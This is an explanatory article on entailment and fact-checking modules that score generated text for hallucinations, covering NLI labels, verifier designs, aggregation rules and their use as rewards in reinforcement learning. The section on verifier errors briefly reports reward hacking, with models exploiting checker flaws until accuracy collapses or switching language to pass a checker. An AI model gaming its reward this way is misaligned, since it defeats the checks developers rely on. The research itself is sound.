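# Entailment and fact-checking modules for penalising hallucinated claims in generated text

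## What do entailment and fact-checking modules check, and what do they penalise?

Entailment and fact-checking modules compare generated text with evidence and lower its score where the evidence does not support it. Developers use them to counter hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the source. An entailment module checks the text against a source supplied with the task, such as the news article being summarised. A fact-checking module must first find evidence, usually through a search engine. Both check individual claims and classify each as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence.

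### Support and truth

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had several systems compress BBC news articles into one sentence each. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's victory in the contest to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. An early GPT model turned it into "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 London mayoral election. That sentence contains, among others, these claims:

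- London is holding a mayoral election. The article is about the race and supports this.
- The election is in 2016. This is true, but the year appears nowhere in the article.
- There is a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. This is false, and the name does not appear in the article either.

A module that tests for support accepts the election but rejects both the year and the invented MP, because the article establishes neither. Researchers call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, so the year 2016 is factual but unfaithful. When the source is wrong, a factual claim can even contradict it. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model correctly answers 1998. A module that checks answers against the context will penalise this one.

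Support also depends on how much evidence the module receives. The article mentions that the sitting mayor will step down "next year", so a reader who knows the publication date can work out that the year is 2016. If the input includes that date, the claim is supported.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark up summaries of 500 articles. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the machine summaries contained something the article did not support. When annotators looked up the best system's hallucinations, they found over 90% to be erroneous, so a penalty on all unsupported claims would have applied mostly to false ones. But 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists also contained unsupported material, because journalists add background, which the researchers presumed to be true. The best system had been pretrained on a large body of general text, and 6.6% of its additions from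 outside the article were true, against 2.2% for a system without pretraining. Current models have learned far more background knowledge, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how many penalised claims would be false today. Maynez and colleagues defended true additions, but noted that the field had no consensus on them.

### Entailment and its three labels

Entailment is looser than logical proof. Under the standard definition, which *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) takes from Dagan and colleagues, one text entails another if people who read the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of sorting pairs of texts by this relation. It became a large-scale machine-learning problem with Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, who collected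 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples:

| NLI label | Example | Verdict on a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Supported |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Not enough evidence |
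| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradicted |

The standard for entailment varies between datasets. Bowman and colleagues required a claim to be "definitely" true, while *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* required it to be "very probably" true, so models trained on the two datasets may label the same claim differently.

Annotators agree least on the neutral label. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) describes neutral as a catch-all for texts that give no strong reason either way and texts that give strong reasons both ways. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people relabel 225 pairs that the 2015 corpus had marked neutral. All five agreed on only 105.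 The pairs came from a comparison of captions with photographs and are not a random sample. Still, average confidence was about 4.7 out of 6 even where the group split three to two, which suggests that the disagreement came more from real differences in reading than from carelessness. Some apparent module errors will be disagreements of this kind.

Contradiction can be hard to judge because two texts conflict only if they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two statements, that a boat sank in the Pacific and that a boat sank in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they describe the same boat. Similarly, if "Zac Goldwin" in the mayoral summary is a garbled "Zac Goldsmith", the article contradicts the claim that he bid for the Labour candidacy, but if Goldwin is someone else, the article doesn't mention him.

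### Kinds of hallucination

The usual classification of hallucinations follows these labels closely. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source and extrinsic hallucinations as those that cannot be verified from it. If the source is an article about the US drug regulator approving the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a claim in the summary that the regulator rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination. A claim about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, is extrinsic and may well be true.

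For questions that arrive without a source, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead call an output an extrinsic hallucination when it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and they treat factuality separately. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, "Tokyo" is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. A fact-checker with current evidence would still penalise it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, and that a hallucination rate means little without it. A broad definition that covers most uses of the term is a claim that contradicts, or is unsupported by, the source or established fact.

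What a module penalises depends heavily on how its designers treat claims without enough evidence. In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checker that extracts claims, writes a search query for each, retrieves ten snippets and labels every claim correct, hallucinated or unverifiable. Their scoring counts unverifiable claims as not hallucinated. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a similar training reward, in which the verifier looks only for contradictions between the response and the retrieved documents. Such a rule keeps the year 2016, but it also keeps Zac Goldwin if no document contradicts him, while a strict rule that penalises unsupported claims removes both.

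### Metric, filter and reward

Developers use these modules in three ways. The mildest is as a metric, which scores a model's outputs without changing them. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, while ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, reached at most 0.20.

A module can also be used before the user sees any output, as a filter that blocks an answer or a reranker that picks the best of several. When Maynez and colleagues used entailment to choose among four systems' summaries, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, though word overlap fell somewhat. They warned that the measure is easy to game because an article always entails its own first sentence.

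The third use of the verdicts is as a reward in training, which changes the model itself. In *MARCH* (2026), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, a single hallucinated claim voids the reward for the whole response.

### How a verdict trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) samples responses to a prompt. The module converts its verdicts on each response into a number, the reward, and penalises a response by lowering that number. An update then makes high-reward responses more probable.

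Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that work, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of four responses are correct but the verifier rejects one of them for its unusual wording, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the advantages are about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training then penalises the rejected correct answer as much as each of the two false ones. If the verifier had rejected all four, every advantage would be zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a group with equal rewards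 contributes almost nothing to learning, however many of its answers are wrong.

Most set-ups also include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting from a reference model, normally its own starting point. The full objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety in the outputs. They also restate the known solution. At the optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$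 the factor is about 22,000. Practical runs need not get that far, but a small $\beta$ offers little shelter to a correct answer that the module scores at zero.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the standard method people supply the preferences, but a fact-checker can rank the pairs instead. A wrong verdict from the fact-checker then does harm mainly when it reverses the order of a pair.

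### Two kinds of error

| | Module accepts the claim | Module flags or penalises the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is correct** | Right verdict | False rejection |
| **Claim is incorrect** | False acceptance | Right verdict |

Whether a verdict is correct depends on the task. Rejecting 2016 is correct if the task is to write a strictly faithful summary, but it is a false rejection if the task is to tell the truth. The terminology also varies. Work on training rewards uses "false positive" for a false acceptance, whereas work on hallucination detection often counts a detected hallucination as the positive, so the same term means a false rejection.

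In a metric, false rejections affect the score more as models improve, because there are more correct claims to reject. Suppose 90% of a model's claims are correct, and the verifier misjudges 10% of correct claims and 10% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 claims, it rejects nine correct ones and accepts one incorrect one. Measured factual precision, the share of claims with a "supported" verdict, is then 82%. A model with 80% correct claims would score 74%. The ranking holds as long as the verifier has the same error rates on both models, though the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

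For a filter, false acceptance is usually worse than false rejection, because the reader sees a false claim that appears to have been checked, whereas a false rejection leads to a retry or an abstention (a response that declines to answer). Rerankers are especially vulnerable to false acceptance. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, sampled 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school maths questions from a small model. A perfect verifier found a correct answer for 77% of the questions, against 21% for a random pick. With 10% of the verifier's verdicts flipped, the figure fell to 53%. On a hard question where only one of the 32 answers is right, a verifier with a 10% flip rate approves on average 0.9 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones.

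As a training reward, the same faulty verifier did hardly any damage. Hou's two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect verifier, since random errors average out over many samples. According to the derivation in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning under GRPO goes in the right direction as long as the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates add up to less than one. But false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same rate. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), average accuracy under GRPO was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false rejections and 46.8 with 10% false acceptances.

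Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that exploitable false acceptances lead to plateaus or collapse. In one experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The initial error rate predicts this damage poorly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared checkers that accepted wrong numbers above and below the true answer with checkers that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checkers accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse models.

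So in training, false acceptance seems worse than false rejection. That evidence comes mostly from mathematics and code, where answers can be checked against a key or a test, and it may understate the harm of repeatedly rejecting the same kind of correct answer. Gupta and Joshi, for example, cite a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

### Verifiable prompts

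Counting either error requires establishing which claims are correct. A prompt is verifiable when there is a reference answer or findable evidence to check the response against. Requests for a poem or a personal opinion are not verifiable.

A short answer needs only one verdict. For the question "When was Google founded?", the reference answer is 1998. Bang and colleagues built a test of such questions from Wikipedia, and another about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, where the right response is to abstain.

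A request to describe how the Ebola vaccine was developed has no single reference answer, but the long response can be split into claims about dates, trials and regulators, and evidence can be found to check each one. The module then has to combine many verdicts into one score, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the verifier. Suppose a response makes 20 claims, all correct, and the verifier wrongly rejects one correct claim in ten. If the score is the share of supported claims, the response gets 90% on average. If every claim must be supported to earn any reward, the response has a 12% chance of earning it, assuming the verifier's errors are independent.

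## How does an entailment model decide whether a source supports a claim?

An entailment model compares two texts. The source, or a passage from it, serves as the premise, and the claim serves as the hypothesis. The computation has five steps:

1. The program joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), with a separator between them.
2. A neural network processes the whole sequence. Compact verifiers usually use an encoder, a network that relates each token to all the others but does not write text.
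3. A final layer produces a raw score $z$ for each NLI label: entailment, neutral and contradiction.
4. The softmax function turns the three raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. The program accepts the claim if the entailment probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

For entailment, step 4 is

$$P(E) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The claim counts as supported at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small verifier of the same name, most verifiers return scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

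Some verifiers have only two labels. MiniCheck merges neutral and contradiction into "unsupported", because contradictions are rare in the data it was built for.

A general-purpose language model can also decide whether a source supports a claim if prompted with both and asked for a yes or no.

### Cutting up the source

Early entailment models did poorly on whole articles. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributed this to their training on pairs of single sentences. Its method splits the article and the summary into sentences, scores each article sentence against each summary sentence, and combines the scores. It reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six datasets, 5 points above earlier work. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it flags, so guessing scores 50%.

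Most later systems cut the source into chunks and keep the best result for each claim:

$$s(c) = \max_k P(E \mid k, c)$$

where $k$ runs over the chunks. The maximum makes sense because one passage is enough to support a claim, and the rest of the article will usually be about something else.

The size of the chunks matters. Large chunks can bury the relevant sentence, and small ones can separate facts that belong together. HallDetect, a system that Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, built around a compact encoder, therefore cuts the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. That gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. It also looks for contradictions and subtracts the strongest one:

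$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(E \mid k, c) - \max_k P(C \mid k, c)$$

The two maxima may come from different chunks. If the source never mentions a claim, both maxima should be low, so the score should be near zero.

### Combining the claims

This example adapts one from Oukelmoun and colleagues, with illustrative probabilities. The source is a news story about a city council approving a $4.2 million light-rail extension that the mayor supported. Two summaries share three supported claims and differ in the fourth.

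| Claim | Highest P(E) | Highest P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the line. | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Construction will begin in March 2026. | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The plan adds three stations. | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Summary A: The new stations will have underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Summary B: The mayor opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The story doesn't mention parking, and it contradicts the claim about the mayor. With a threshold of 0.5 throughout, three common rules give these results:

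| Rule | Summary A (parking) | Summary B (mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the entailment probabilities | 0.72, accepted | 0.75, accepted |
| Minimum of the entailment probabilities | 0.06, rejected | 0.18, rejected |
| One confident contradiction flags the response | 0.21, accepted | 0.86, rejected |

The mean accepts both summaries and ranks the one that contradicts the source above the one that adds to it, because it doesn't include the contradiction probability. A single low-scoring claim also affects the mean less as responses get longer. If 19 other claims each scored 0.95, the parking claim would lower the mean only to 0.91. The minimum rejects both summaries, and only the contradiction rule distinguishes contradicting the source from adding to it.

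HallDetect flags a response if any claim's score is zero or below, which happens when the strongest contradiction at least equals the strongest support. Even a weak contradiction can be enough: the parking claim scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15, so HallDetect flags Summary A as well. If all scores are positive, HallDetect flags the response when their geometric mean is 0.5 or lower.

This makes the response's score drop abruptly when a claim's score falls below zero, and unmentioned claims tend to score close to zero. Suppose nine claims score 0.9 and the tenth scores 0.01. The geometric mean is 0.57 and the response passes. If the tenth claim scores −0.01 instead, the response gets the worst possible mark. Noise in the classifier can therefore determine the outcome for a response that adds one fact to an otherwise faithful summary.

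### From edited sentences to purpose-built verifiers

FactCC, from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), was one of the first classifiers made for this task. Human labels were too expensive, so its developers used rules to generate training data. They took random sentences from articles as consistent claims and then edited them. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), they produced further consistent claims by translating a sentence into another language and back, and inconsistent ones by negating it or swapping a name, number or pronoun.

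All of these claims stayed close to the article's wording, and the classifier failed on summaries that rephrased it heavily. In later tests, which *Falsesum* (2022) summarises, FactCC did well only on easier data, where summaries that copy the source tend to be right and those that reword it tend to be wrong. On such data a verifier can score well by measuring word overlap.

AlignScore (2023) broadened the training data to 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification, all converted into pairs of context and claim. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence of the response against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores.

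A verifier can improve when it is trained on less but cleaner data. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found that many of the model-generated "wrong" answers in AlignScore's training set were the same as the right answer or close to it, so AlignScore had learned from examples that marked correct answers as unsupported. They cleaned the data, kept about a tenth of it, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained a new model on the result. They then measured how reliably each model scored consistent texts above inconsistent ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Across four benchmarks with 33 datasets, their model averaged 83.1 and AlignScore 79.6.

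MiniCheck targets claims that need more than one sentence of evidence. It splits a claim into single facts and has GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only together. GPT-4 then works all the sentences into a document. Leaving one sentence out produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. MiniCheck combines 14,000 such examples with 21,000 difficult pairs from an existing NLI dataset.

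*MiniCheck* introduces LLM-AggreFact, a test set combining ten datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. The paper reports an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% for its best model, 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, which sells retrieval-based question answering. Vectara uses it for a public leaderboard of language models, which counts any summary scoring below 0.5 as a hallucination. The first version, from 2023, could read only 512 tokens. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* illustrates the improvement since then with a summary of the film *Boyhood* that names a director and two writers, although the source paragraph names none. The old version gave the summary 0.98 and the new one gave it 0.26. Richard Linklater did direct *Boyhood*,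 so the new version penalises some information that is true but missing from the source.

HHEM's results also show that a threshold of 0.5 can miss most hallucinated summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the company's free model, HHEM-2.1-Open, with its commercial one, HHEM-2.3. On news summaries from RAGTruth, a benchmark of model outputs written from supplied documents, the free model caught at most 38% of the hallucinated summaries and the commercial one at least 76%. The free model's median score for hallucinated summaries was 0.64 or higher, so more than half of them passed the threshold.

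Longer sources had mixed effects. On interview summaries, the free model's balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 63% when the source exceeded 4,608 characters, while the commercial model stayed at 78%. On meeting summaries, both models did better with longer sources. The vendor ran these tests itself, and the results support a product it sells.

### Guided reasoning, small reasoning models and compact encoders

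Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to make the verifier show which passage its verdict rests on. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, did this with a prompt. It guides a language model through three steps:

- **Decomposition:** split the claim into sub-claims.
- **Attribution:** for each sub-claim, find the passage that supports or contradicts it, or mark it neutral if there is none.
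- **Aggregation:** accept the claim only if the source entails every sub-claim.

The CLATTER study tested eight models on 1,500 claims, 500 each from search-engine answers, long-form answers and interview summaries. Half of the claims were supported. For the four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, average accuracy rose from 76.3% with a plain yes-or-no prompt to 80.1% with CLATTER. The other four gained about half as much, and all four got worse on the interview summaries. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored between 80% and 87%. All eight models are now dated, and stronger ones may gain less from CLATTER.

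Most of the benefit seems to come from attribution. In a smaller test with 100 claims per dataset, decomposition alone lowered average accuracy by about 0.8 points compared with the plain prompt. Adding the distinction between neutral and contradicted raised it to 0.8 points above the plain prompt, and adding attribution raised it to 2.3 points above. The researchers also read two models' reasoning on 40 claims and found correct attribution for about 70% of sub-claims with the plain prompt and at least 97% with CLATTER.

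*MiniCheck* had also found little value in decomposition. Splitting each sentence into two to four facts raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4 points, and it multiplied the cost by two to four.

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to reason about whether a document supports a claim, give a verdict and justify it from the document. They had a larger model write supported and unsupported claims for 86,000 web documents. They then trained HalluGuard to prefer a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Before training, they discarded pairs of answers where the 32-billion-parameter model's verdict disagreed with the intended label or where two other models did not both prefer its answer.

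On LLM-AggreFact, which had grown to eleven datasets, HalluGuard averaged 75.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the same model before this training and 67.6% for HalluGuard with its reasoning switched off. GPT-4o averaged 75.9%, and a newer MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters averaged 77.4%.

Its detailed results on RAGTruth show what such averages mean for correct claims:

| | HalluGuard accepts | HalluGuard flags |
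|---|---|---|
| **Supported claims** | 13,649 | 1,396 |
| **Hallucinated claims** | 282 | 984 |

HalluGuard wrongly flagged only 9% of the supported claims and missed 22% of the hallucinated ones. But supported claims were so much more common that they made up 59% of the claims it flagged. Penalising every flagged claim would therefore mostly penalise claims that the source supports.

HallDetect reduces computation by using a small language model to extract up to ten claims and an encoder with 435 million parameters to check them. The language model copies the claims' wording so that it doesn't correct errors by accident. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect with three different extraction models on four benchmarks and compared it with other methods that run on a consumer graphics card. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it caught 96% to 100% of the hallucinated summaries.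 The same encoder caught only 52% when it compared the whole summary with the whole article.

Between 36% and 42% of the summaries that HallDetect flagged were faithful, compared with 17% for the single pass. On dialogue summaries, at least 78% of its flags were wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, because they designed the system for audits, where a missed error is worse than a false alarm. They did not compare it with MiniCheck, the most similar system, and they name that comparison as the most important next experiment.

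HallDetect's higher catch rate comes from a comparison that replaces a whole multi-sentence summary with separate claims and also changes the chunking and the scoring rule. It therefore does not show that splitting single sentences into facts helps. *MiniCheck* and CLATTER, by contrast, started from single sentences.

### Where entailment fails as a test

#### Evidence in several places

Taking the best chunk assumes that one chunk contains all the evidence. If page 1 supports the first half of a claim and page 9 supports the second, neither chunk entails the whole claim, and the model marks a correct claim as unsupported. Splitting the claim helps only if each part can be checked on its own. *MiniCheck* reports that none of its test datasets requires evidence from widely separated passages or from several documents, so good results on them don't show how well a model handles such cases.

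Splitting a claim can also lead the model to accept a false one. Eliav and colleagues give the example of a source that mentions two women named Ann Jansson, a former footballer and a race walker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A response that merges them into one medal-winning footballer is false, but the source supports each half of it. The CLATTER prompt also asks the model to check combinations of facts. In the cases the researchers examined by hand, the models carried out this step but never found a contradiction with it.

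Pronouns cause similar trouble. If a chunk begins with "she" and the name is in the previous chunk, the verifier cannot identify the person. Oukelmoun and colleagues call this kind of lost reference the main bottleneck in HallDetect and say that it produces false contradictions.

#### Wording, numbers and dates

An entailment model can accept an unsupported claim because its wording resembles the source, or reject a supported one over a trivial difference. Wang and colleagues found both errors in AlignScore. When the source said Napoleon married Marie Louise, who was 18, AlignScore scored a claim about "Mari Louze" at 0.97. When the source put the elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 ft, it scored a claim with "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and the same claim with "2000 ft" at 0.02. Wang and colleagues' own model, whose training data included rewritten numbers, scored the "2000 ft" claim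 at 0.86 and the claim with the misspelt name at 0.44.

A claim and a source that give different dates contradict each other only if they refer to the same person or event. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the evidence is that "he" made his debut in 2009. The evidence sentence alone doesn't establish that "he" is Khan, but the entailment model still classified the pair as a contradiction.

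#### Training pairs that assume a shared event

This last error comes from how researchers built the training data. Annotators usually assume that both texts in an NLI pair describe the same situation, as with the two statements about a sinking boat. Chen and colleagues cite a pair from the corpus of Bowman and colleagues. The premise is that a black race car starts up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, but the two sentences are unrelated unless we assume they describe the same scene. A model trained on many such pairs learns to treat different statements as contradictory.

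That does little harm when the premise is about the same thing. But a fact-checker retrieves passages that are often about something else, and even a single news article covers several people and events.

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues took claims from two fact-checking datasets and paired them with Wikipedia sentences, mostly from the wrong pages. They kept pairs that a widely used entailment model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, and relabelled 1,143 of them by hand:

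| Label by hand | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 905 |
| Ambiguous, because the texts may or may not refer to the same thing | 135 |
| Contradiction | 66 |
| Entailment | 37 |

Only 9% of the pairs had a clear relation of either kind. The researchers chose pairs where the model was likely to fail, so the error rate is not typical of ordinary use. Some of the errors involved true claims. For example, the model found a contradiction between the claim that "Same Old Love" is a work of music and a sentence listing the television shows and award ceremonies where it was performed.

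The researchers then trained a new model on five NLI datasets and tested it on the same pairs. When it predicted a contradiction, it was right 16% of the time, compared with 8% after training on the Bowman corpus alone. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose model from 2023 given eight examples in its prompt, reached 37%.

To fix this, Chen and colleagues removed training pairs labelled entailment or contradiction if the two texts shared very few words, since those labels probably depended on the assumption. The share of contradiction verdicts that were right rose from 16% to 20%, but the share of real contradictions the model found fell from 92% to 85%. The filter also removes examples in which a correct claim uses entirely different words from its evidence, which verifiers already handle poorly.

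The harm from these false verdicts depends on the aggregation rule. A verifier that takes the highest entailment probability over many chunks ignores false contradictions, but each additional chunk gives it another chance to find a false entailment and accept an unsupported claim. If one contradiction is enough to flag a response, each additional chunk instead adds a chance of a false flag. If each of 31 chunks had an independent 1% chance of producing a false contradiction strong enough to flag the response, a single true claim would get the response flagged 27% of the time. HallDetect's chunks overlap, so its errors will tend to coincide and the real figure would be lower, but the risk still grows with every claim in the response.

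## How is a claim checked when no source is supplied?

When no source is supplied, a wrong verdict can result from a badly extracted claim, a poor search query or an off-topic web page, as well as from an error in the entailment step.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. The response includes this invented sentence: "He co-founded the company in California in 1995, sketched its first logo himself and became the most inspiring boss in the industry." A typical fact-checker handles it in seven steps:

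1. A language model extracts the claims, such as "He co-founded the company in 1995".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone: "Jensen Huang co-founded NVIDIA in 1995". This is decontextualisation. Without it, a search engine can't tell who "he" is.
3. The model drops claims that no evidence could settle, such as the opinion about the most inspiring boss.
4. The program turns each claim into a search query, or uses the claim itself as the query.
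5. A search returns passages, often only the short snippets that appear under each result.
6. A verifier compares the claim with the passages. They support California and contradict 1995, because Huang and his partners founded NVIDIA in 1993. If no passage mentions who drew the logo, the verdict on that claim is not enough evidence.
7. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

The score depends heavily on the first three steps. Splitting the sentence into single facts gives five claims (the founding, the place, the year, the logo and the opinion). Evidence supports two of them, so factual precision is 40%. Dropping the opinion raises it to 50%. If the place and year stay attached to the founding, only two claims remain, and both fail because one has the wrong year and the other has no evidence. Factual precision is then 0%, although the evidence is the same in all three cases.

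### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 shaped this pipeline:

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Every single fact | Every single fact | Only verifiable events and states, with their details |
| Decontextualisation | None | A separate model call for each claim | During extraction, using nearby sentences |
| Filtering | None in the automatic version | A relevance check for each claim | Skips opinions, advice and fiction |
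| Evidence | The person's Wikipedia article | Google Search | Google Search, with the claim as the query |
| Verdicts | Two | Two | Three, merged into two |
| Score | Factual precision | F1@K | F1@K |

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks single facts because a whole sentence can mix supported and unsupported ones. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them were mixed in this way. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators about $4 per biography to check every fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. In the automatic version, one language model splits the biography into facts, a retriever picks passages from Wikipedia, and another model judges each fact true or false.

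FActScore can leave pronouns unresolved because the article to check against is already known. "His notable film credits include The Game" is clear enough next to an article about the actor in question. But a single article may not contain enough evidence. Annotators rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* because the article about Arbore doesn't mention this, although the article about *Românul* does.

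SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches the web instead, so it can check responses on many more topics. This requires decontextualisation, and SAFE also uses a model to check whether each claim is relevant to the question. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that the relevance check was unreliable when SAFE was run on five texts. It removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were in fact relevant. One of these gave a castle's construction dates in answer to a question about beautiful castles.

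SAFE also kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged. Song and colleagues show it extracting "3.2 is a number" from one text. From another, it extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. Such overlap means a response gains or loses credit several times for what is really one statement.

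VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, and keeps details such as time and place attached. The model processes the response one sentence at a time, and is also given the question, up to three earlier sentences and one later one so that it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. It extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and almost none from short stories. Three raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. That result is less impressive than it looks, because they were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce.

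Some claims are hard to split into parts that can be checked separately. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a great martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't establish that the victory strengthened the reputation. Checking the claim whole avoids falsely accepting it on that evidence, but few web pages state such a connection outright, so correct claims of this kind often lack enough evidence.

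### Precision, recall and F1@K

FActScore is the average factual precision of a model's responses. If a response contains $|C|$ claims and the verifier judges $S$ of them supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}$$

A response can score well on this measure by saying very little. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore also leaves abstentions out of the average.

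SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a measure of recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a fixed budget $K$. They then take the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If no claim is supported, the score is zero. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models under comparison, which was 26 for biographies. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and 16 are supported. Precision is 16/20 = 0.80, recall is 16/26 = 0.62, and F1@26 is 0.70. Here it is beside a shorter and a longer biography:

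| Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at K = 26 | F1@26 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

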